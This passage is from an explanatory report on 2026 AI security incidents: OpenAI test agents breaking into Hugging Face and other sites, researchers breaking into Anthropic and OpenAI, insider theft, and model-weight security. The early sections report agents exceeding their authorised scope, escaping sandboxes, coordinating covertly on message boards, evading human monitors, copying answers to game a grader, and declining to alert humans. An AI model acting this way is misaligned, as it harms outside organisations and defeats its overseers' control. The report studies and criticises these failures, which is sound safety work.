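Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to its own break-in. OpenAI learned from this that it was the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

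Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI gives the dates of the warnings.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 13 May | Agents began leaving one another notes, and one used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials | Found this later |
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
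| 27 June | An alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | Staff on call advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of the internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Restarted the cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | Found this later |

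The June decision to let the hacking test continue looks especially bad because staff knew the agents were communicating through a service that wasn't meant for it. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't understand the importance of the message board when they rebuilt the service in July. This may well be true, but it means that what staff knew in June either didn't reach the people who approved the restart or didn't worry them enough.

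OpenAI now has another system read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. The company claims this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the attack, when it already knew what to look for, so the claim isn't good evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

### What OpenAI and METR each concluded

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. It also traces the behavior to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did before earning a high score. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high score, so training made similar cheating more likely. During one of the research model's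 training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task.

This suggests the attack was less unusual than OpenAI's phrase implies. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior had appeared more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considers the break-in a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developer intends) as much as of security. Agents can also face impossible tasks outside tests, such as when a customer asks one to summarize a file it has no permission to open.

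OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers use. A reduction that large might still not have prevented this attack. If there had been seven attacking agents instead of 700, they would have had much more trouble getting deep into Hugging Face. But a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first flaw, so seven could have been enough to start the attack.

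OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the answers. METR looked mainly at the agents' reasoning and concluded instead that most were trying to learn how the grader worked. It used AI to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the grader and about 30 mainly wanted answers or records of earlier attempts, though many wanted both. If METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

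METR found that the agents recognized they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope but added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access, on the grounds that this would be manipulation. In about 1,300 records, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

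METR's evidence is unusually detailed but has important limits. Three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behavior arose in training. The records were far too long to read, so METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze them. METR caught several of the model's mistakes and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. METR took no payment, but it admits that it didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about how to present its findings.

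These limits cast more doubt on the numbers than on the main conclusion. The investigators could read what the agents wrote about being out of scope, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want those statements published.

### Other break-ins and intrusions

Hugging Face was the worst case OpenAI had found by October, but there were many others. The published totals are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

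| Number | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Organizations that OpenAI had notified by 26 September | OpenAI |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing | OpenAI, according to California's lawsuit |
| 27 | Such incidents that OpenAI had made public by 16 November | California's lawsuit |
| 44 | Incidents at several major developers, including agents that faked results | METR |

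A notice from OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that its agents broke into an organization. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI told the organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and admitted that some agents had used internet access in unintended ways or lacked the right restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives the September cutoff. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records at the time, so the total could grow. METR's count, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, covers only incidents that METR had documented by then.

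California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a library of shared code.

Outsiders discovered some of the activity before OpenAI disclosed it. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German community wiki, where the agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup. The agents were quite likely connected to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, though anyone can choose such a name, and the activity stopped abruptly after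 visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site.

Anthropic's disclosures are harder to tally. On 30 July it announced that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's October prospectus put the number of models involved at four.

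The disclosures cover four incidents and the prospectus refers to four models, so the two figures don't necessarily describe the same cases. The simplest way to reconcile them is that the September incident involved a model not mentioned in the July announcement. If it involved one of the three earlier models, Anthropic must have known of a fourth model that neither announcement mentioned.

Meta has also found that its AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. The companies' incident totals can't show which company has the safest agents, because one that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

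### Bad isolation, bad instructions or a bad decision by the model

Reports on these incidents often fail to distinguish three causes. A test may fail to keep its agents off the internet. Its instructions may wrongly describe a real system as a simulation. Or an agent may knowingly access a system without permission.

Poor isolation contributed to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents needed internet access to carry it out. OpenAI has since restricted its test networks and at times paused training. But on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defenses, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in, according to IBTimes UK.

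Still, bad isolation explains only how the agents reached Hugging Face. An employee who finds a neighbor's door unlocked doesn't have to walk in.

If bad instructions caused a break-in, the people who wrote the test would be mostly to blame. For example, a developer might tell an agent to break into a fictional company called Northfield and promise that everything it can reach is simulated. If the test is accidentally connected to the internet and a real Northfield exists, the agent could attack a real company while doing exactly what it was told. Anthropic described its July tests as misconfigured, which could mean a mistake like this or bad isolation. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence suggests that the instructions were not at fault, because they permitted only one route to the flag and the agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

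A test by the British AI Security Institute gives the clearest evidence that a model can overstep its authority even when it is properly isolated. The Institute put agents in a fully simulated environment and measured how often they attacked a software supplier outside their task without being asked. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

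OpenAI's cyber filters, which protect the released version, were off during the test, so the result doesn't mean that nearly a third of Astra's customers will see such an attack. A model may also behave differently in an environment that appears simulated. Part of the increase could reflect greater skill, because the Institute counted completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. In that case, more capable models will cause more damage even if they attempt no more attacks.

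The causes need different fixes. Better isolation is the most urgent because it helps in every case and doesn't depend on understanding the model. Clear instructions are easy to write, but they wouldn't have stopped agents that ignored their existing instructions. Changing what training rewards is the hardest, because developers want agents that keep working when a task gets difficult, and customers pay for that persistence when they leave an agent to fix a program overnight. But OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

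### Why outsiders carry the risk

A professional security tester gets written permission from a system's owner before attacking it. The tester and owner agree on what the tester may touch, when the test will take place and whom to call if something breaks. Hugging Face hadn't given permission or agreed to any terms, so its staff had to treat the intrusion as a real attack. For the first week, they didn't know that the attacker was an AI developer that could have helped them.

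The other victims had even less to do with AI testing. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, to leave one another links (Fortune, 2026). They also requested a single page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, which left someone's access key in a publicly readable log.

Agents can also expose an outside organization to other attackers. During the Hugging Face attack, agents copied material from private datasets into public ones, where a criminal who came across it could have taken it without any hacking skill.

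A customer of OpenAI can manage its risk by limiting an agent's permissions, negotiating over liability or choosing another developer. The teacher can't use these measures, because she has no contract to negotiate and probably no reason to suspect that an AI company is using the site. She can fix known flaws and protect her passwords, but the agents at Hugging Face also used flaws that nobody had found before.

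Developers also have too little reason to prevent such harm, because they gain from running more tests while other people bear part of the damage. Even if any one agent rarely misbehaves, running many of them can lead to several break-ins. A developer that runs 50,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outside system, should expect about five.

Testing models for hacking ability benefits the public and should continue, because a developer that never did it could release a dangerous model without knowing it. But developers should test in a properly closed environment, since they didn't need Hugging Face's systems to measure that ability.

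### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper oversight (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety and letting agents into other people's systems, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

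The first claim looks stronger. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, while NPR reports that the company has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI's list of missed warnings will also make it hard to argue that nobody could have seen the attack coming. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because Hugging Face reported little harm to its customers. The state relies partly on the harm such agents could do to hospitals, banks or power grids.

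OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seems to target it alone for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It said it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office, which accuses the company of stonewalling. The point about other developers is fair and supports applying the same rules to all of them, but it does little to answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its own alarms.

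California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organizations it is suing. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue. The court could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

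No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK.

The federal inquiries are at an earlier stage than California's suit. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That investigation could matter more to the industry than the suit because it covers several developers and could show whether OpenAI was more careless than the others or whether its conduct was only better documented.

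## Outside researchers who broke into Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, three security researchers broke into OpenAI, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, a startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Both groups reported their findings to the developer, so outsiders know more about these break-ins than they would about most real thefts. Both got in through ordinary software, such as a help forum and business tools, and didn't have to defeat the protections on an AI model.

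### What Cathedral says it reached and what Anthropic confirms

Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, one part of the program covers flaws in Anthropic's systems, and an invitation-only part covers universal jailbreaks of Claude.

The Washington Post reported the break-in on 26 October, based on a draft of Cathedral's report. Inc. Russia, which summarizes the Post's article in detail, writes that Cathedral exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Cathedral also warned the makers of that software, whose names aren't public.

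| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Cathedral could read | Slack messages about advanced models, meeting transcripts, pay data, job offers | A limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records |
| What it couldn't read | No claim reported | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code, model weights |
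| Time needed | Under 12 hours of work by AI agents | Several days of attempts on Anthropic's own software before the switch to suppliers' tools |
| Conduct | Kept access to data to a minimum | Didn't disclose everything it did, and exaggerated the danger to national security |

The two accounts are mostly consistent. Pay data and job offers would normally be in a personnel system, and a sales system could easily contain meeting transcripts. The biggest uncertainty is about Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anthropic doesn't mention it in its description, though Slack could count as an IT system. Which channels Cathedral could read matters a great deal, because a channel where researchers compare training methods is much more sensitive than one where staff plan social events.

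TechRadar writes that Cathedral's human researchers failed for days before its AI agents succeeded in hours. This seems to combine two separate claims. According to UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days on Anthropic's own software before turning to outside tools. The 12-hour figure comes from Cathedral. Even if both are right, the agents had an easier target, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between people and agents. They may be better evidence that Anthropic's own software was hard to break into. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* also points out that the published details don't show how much the agents did without human help.

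Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", and the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That is better than learning of a break-in from the intruder, but "some" means the monitoring may have missed the rest, and a thief could copy many messages in a few hours. Anthropic switched off the affected tools until their suppliers confirmed the fixes, and it found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

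### The argument over the bounty's rules

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing all its activity inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible. That doesn't really answer the accusation, because a tester can open only a few files and still leave some out of the report.

Requiring full disclosure is reasonable. If Anthropic doesn't know everything that Cathedral touched, it can't be sure which passwords to change or which customers to warn. It also has to rely on its own records to determine what Cathedral didn't reach, and it says only that its monitoring detected part of the activity. But outsiders can't judge the accusation without comparing a list of what Cathedral did with a list of what it reported, and neither is public. TechRadar couldn't establish whether Anthropic would pay a bounty.

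### Who benefits from each version

Cathedral sells the kind of work it did on Anthropic. Four former staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the company in 2026 to build offensive and defensive cyber tools for the American military. It had raised $160 million by July at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation* (2026). Breaking into Anthropic advertised its services, and three federal agencies have since hired it.

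Cathedral also has political ties. One founder, Gavin Kliger, was until recently the Pentagon's chief data officer and was involved in its legal fight with Anthropic, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Cathedral, nasce la nuova rivale di Palantir per la difesa americana*. Two investors on the company's board, Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, had supported Trump and DOGE. An unnamed senior Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could get in, the Chinese might not be far behind.

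*The Right Answer to AI-Enabled Hacking Is Defensive Overmatch*, a partisan newsletter article from Amuse on X, treats the case as a reason to speed up work on defensive AI rather than pause AI development.

Anthropic also had a reason to play down the break-in, since it was about to sell shares to the public. Both sides' interests are good reason to doubt their descriptions of how serious the break-in was, but there is little doubt that it happened, because Anthropic confirms it.

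Alex Stamos, now the security chief at the AI startup Cognition, is a more useful judge. In June he organized the open letter against the government's order on Anthropic's models, so he isn't an obvious opponent of the company. After studying Cathedral's findings, he called them serious, according to Inc. Russia. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is an acute problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic also had a gap in how it dealt with software suppliers and could have done better.

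TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that other security specialists saw a basic lapse in managing outside software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. Their view makes the case less remarkable as a demonstration of AI, but it still reflects poorly on Anthropic.

### How Hacktron got into OpenAI with Claude

Hacktron, a small security firm whose researchers work in India, went further than Cathedral in one respect, because it reached OpenAI's code. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) describes how its three researchers combined two flaws. One was in Discourse, the open-source software that runs OpenAI's public help forum, and the other was in OpenAI's own login system. Together, the flaws let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several employees. (Codex is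 OpenAI's coding agent.)

They used those accounts to reach an internal code repository. They proved they had access by submitting a harmless pull request (a proposed code change), then stopped. Hacktron says this took less than 72 hours from the first look, and that OpenAI had a fix in place about 14 hours after the report.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, not Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack* (2026). They mainly used Claude to turn a known type of flaw into reliable attack code. They let it try repeatedly on a test copy of the forum before using the result on the real one. Hacktron argues that the difficulty of this work used to give companies some protection, and that AI is removing it. A security firm gains attention by making such a claim, but the low cost of the attack supports it. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on Claude,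 according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500. After the cost of Claude, that left at least $3,500 for three people. The payment covered only the login flaw, because OpenAI's bounty program didn't allow testing of the forum.

OpenAI has a fair reason for this limit, since it shouldn't encourage strangers to attack software that other people maintain. But real attackers don't obey such rules, and a researcher who did would never have found the full route into OpenAI, which started at the forum. A developer could deal with this by agreeing with its suppliers on a test copy that researchers may attack, though it would then have to pay for more tests and bounties.

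### Why one weak supplier can be enough

Business tools are useful largely because they can read one another's data. Suppose a company buys a tool that writes up its meetings. The tool needs the meeting times, so an administrator clicks "allow" and the calendar service gives the tool a token, which is a long secret code that works as a stored permission. The tool's supplier keeps the token and sends it to the calendar service whenever the tool looks something up. If the tool also posts summaries to Slack, the supplier keeps a second token for that.

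Anyone who steals a token can usually do whatever the tool could do, until the token expires or somebody cancels it. The thief doesn't need a password and often won't face a second login check, because the administrator passed that check when approving the tool. The requests also appear to come from a tool that the company trusts.

Public reports don't describe exactly how Cathedral got from the suppliers' software to Anthropic's data, but Stamos's comment about connected applications suggests that stored permissions of this kind were part of the problem. The role of these permissions is clearer in the OpenAI case. Hacktron's founder said that the employees' accounts gave access to connected services, including Outlook, Slack and the code-storage service GitHub. Those services were connected to OpenAI's own product, and any business that links ChatGPT or Claude to its mailboxes takes a similar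 risk.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". For example, suppose 20 suppliers each hold a token that can read a company's Slack messages. In a given year, 19 of them each have a 0.1% chance of letting a thief in, and the other has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the company has about a 12% chance of having its messages stolen. Eliminating the risk from the 19 safer suppliers would only lower this to 10%, while dropping the riskiest one would lower it to about 2%.

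Krell's rule holds only if the weak supplier has access to something valuable. A careless catering supplier with no tokens can't leak much. A company can therefore protect itself without making every supplier excellent, by giving each tool access to less data, making tokens expire quickly, and canceling unused ones. This is less convenient, because tools stop working when their tokens expire and employees have to approve them again.

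Criminals already use this route, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did when they breached a single software supplier to get its customers' data.

A supplier can also leak data without giving anyone access to its customer's systems. This happened to OpenAI in 2025 through Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software records how people use a website. OpenAI's *Open AI Third-party security incident*, a notice to affected customers, lists names, email addresses and technical details of API accounts, such as user IDs, among the exposed data. Many of these customers had probably never heard of Mixpanel.

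### How hiring and sales add connections

Cathedral reached sales, personnel and IT systems, which a company expands as it grows. Anthropic gained about 3,300 employees in the year to September 2026, or about nine a day. A company hiring this fast may want separate tools to track applicants, schedule interviews, check backgrounds, send offers and run payroll. Anthropic's number of large customers also grew more than twelvefold that year, and salespeople need tools for tasks such as recording calls, signing contracts and sending bills.

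The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and 30 tools can form 435. Most pairs never need to exchange data, but someone still has to decide which connections to allow. A security reviewer who needs two days for each new tool can check about ten a month. If departments ask for 30 a month, the company has to hire two more reviewers, make its staff wait, or approve some tools without a proper review. New employees also tend to know less about which tools they may connect.

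A large company can at least pay for the extra reviewers and require suppliers to meet its security standards. The number of outside tools that Anthropic and OpenAI use isn't public, so it's hard to say how well either company has kept up.

### What a thief gains without the weights

A thief who gets only messages and personnel records can't run Claude or ChatGPT, but could still learn how to build a better model. Researchers' messages often record what worked and what failed, and a rival who knows an approach failed can avoid using months of computing on it.

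A hacker had already got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and taken details of how the company designed its AI, though not its code or user data, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual. NDTV adds that the details concerned GPT-4 and that OpenAI says the hacker saw only channels open to the whole company. A developer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 complained that the company discussed critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*.

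Meeting transcripts can reveal release dates, prices and unsolved security problems. Pay records and job offers would help a rival outbid Anthropic for a researcher, or a spy service find an employee who feels underpaid. A competitor could use the customer list to sell its own models.

Such material also makes it easier to deceive people later. An attacker who has read a recent transcript can write to an engineer in a manager's name, mention the right project and ask for access to a file. OpenAI warned customers about convincing fake emails after the Mixpanel leak for a similar reason. Someone who knows a customer's name, email address and user ID can write a believable warning about their account and ask for an API key.

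### How much the break-ins prove

The two cases are good evidence that a small, skilled team using AI can quickly break into a leading developer's systems. They involve different teams and different companies, and both developers confirmed that the researchers had found real flaws. The exact times are less certain because they come from the researchers.

The published cases don't show how often outside researchers succeed in breaking into these companies, because failed attempts don't make the news. The public record would look much the same whether one attempt in three worked or one in a hundred.

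The break-ins also don't show that either team could have taken model weights. Anthropic says that Cathedral reached neither weights nor code. OpenAI says that the repository Hacktron entered doesn't contain weights, although employees had long worried about how much else it contains. Hacktron's pull request was only a proposal, and a reviewer might have rejected a malicious one. Weights are also very large, so an intruder would have to move far more data than a few transcripts without anyone noticing.

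On the other hand, both teams held back. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't stop after proving it had got in. It could read messages for months, learn who has access to the weights and then go after those people. It would also have to stay hidden for that long, which neither Cathedral nor Hacktron tried to do.

To find out how far such an intruder would get, the developers could give outside testers the access that Cathedral or Hacktron had and ask them to try to reach the weights. They may already do this privately. If they published how far the testers got, but not the route, customers and governments would learn much more than they would from another report of a successful entry.

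## Insiders and the theft of model weights

Employees already have some of the access that Cathedral and Hacktron gained by breaking in. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a meeting room that the company's executives use. He has pleaded not guilty.

### The recorder in the meeting room

On 30 September, OpenAI's security staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. Investigators believe it had been there for about two days. Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports allegations that the engineer, Alfozan, had no permission to use the room. That week, someone had allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about continuous recording and remote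 listening. On 5 October, a camera allegedly filmed him looking behind the television, and staff found a second recorder in a bag that also held his wallet.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan searched company documents with an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees. He allegedly wanted to know about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, his home country, and which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report republished by NDTV. Such a tool can find in seconds what might take an employee days to collect by hand, including an employee who means to misuse it. But it can also log every query, which makes a careless insider easier to catch.

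The case looked less like espionage in November than it had in October. Prosecutors had cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture, and a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Judge Alex Tse refused him bail. In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. The following week, on 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

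At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, because an engineer may have confidential files for his job. Prosecutors also objected to the defense treating their investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The only charge is intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

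OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

### What a Google engineer took

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is better established because it went to trial. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. He had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. They would help someone build the infrastructure to train models, but they didn't contain model weights.

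Ding was meanwhile setting up his own AI company in China, and told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office. Comparing badge records with login locations might have exposed him sooner.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his thefts would help the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding must also pay more than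 $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

Former Google engineer Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that five Chinese entities were sanctioned.

In both cases, officials spoke of a threat to national security before proving that a foreign state was involved. Employees can have ordinary reasons to steal, such as starting a company or getting a better job, and a developer has to prevent theft whether or not a government is behind it.

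### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In a Reuters report published in November, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees went to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

One complaint was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that held most of its code. Anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Big software companies often work this way because it lets an engineer find and fix a problem in another team's code. The monorepo was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, though it has since restricted access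 to sensitive work.

Three of the people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes (closed environments where researchers test new models). Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes weren't always checked.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", meaning that China could easily get in and study the company's technology. He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked OpenAI's messaging system that year.

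OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the monorepo contains no weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters's sources. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

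The critics are unnamed, and some may have left OpenAI on bad terms. But in July Hacktron got into the monorepo and OpenAI's test agents escaped through an internal tool, and both incidents support the critics' claims. Moving a quarter of the production engineers also suggests management had come to see a serious problem. Reuters gives no figures for what those engineers have fixed, so it's hard to tell how much safer OpenAI has become.

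### What stolen weights allow

Stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable chips, whereas using stolen research notes still takes a skilled team and a great deal of computing. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 1 terabyte and would just fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but a spy agency or criminal gang may need to run only a few copies of the model.

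Stealing a model's weights frees the thief from the developer's safeguards and also puts customers who still use the original model at greater risk. With a private copy, an attacker could test thousands of hidden instructions without the developer seeing them, then send only the most successful ones to a bank's assistant that runs on the same model.

A developer can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen token, because the copy works without any connection to the developer. Police might seize a computer, but they can't know whether the thief made another copy first. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people continued to pass them around. Although Meta had chosen to share those weights with outsiders,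 weights stolen from a guarded system would be just as hard to recall.

The developer can reduce the thief's commercial gain by releasing a better model, but a stolen model that can find flaws in software today will still be able to find them next year.

As of December 2025, no official body had confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier developer. None of the 2026 prosecutions and break-ins described here is a confirmed case either. The American government accused Moonshot of distillation, not of stealing weights.

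This record is only moderately reassuring, because a successful thief would try to leave no trace, and a developer that noticed a theft might not disclose it. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should treat any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to report such incidents, counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it does not require a developer to report the theft of even its best model until someone is hurt.

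### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale for protecting model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level (SL) should probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. RAND also roughly estimates what each class can spend on a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
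|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

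A developer would need SL3 to defend against an employee like Ding, and SL4 or SL5 if a foreign intelligence service were directing the employee. RAND's recommendations include storing weights on as few systems as possible, giving fewer people access to them, and using chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

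AI may have made the attacker budgets in RAND's security levels out of date. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI cost less than $3,000 in AI use. Leaving aside the researchers' skill and time, that is closer to the resources of an SL2 attacker than an SL3 one. The researchers didn't reach any model weights, so the break-in doesn't show which security level protects them. But it suggests that a small budget is now enough for an attack that would have needed a larger team in 2024, and a developer that met SL3 then may be less well protected today.

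### What developers claim

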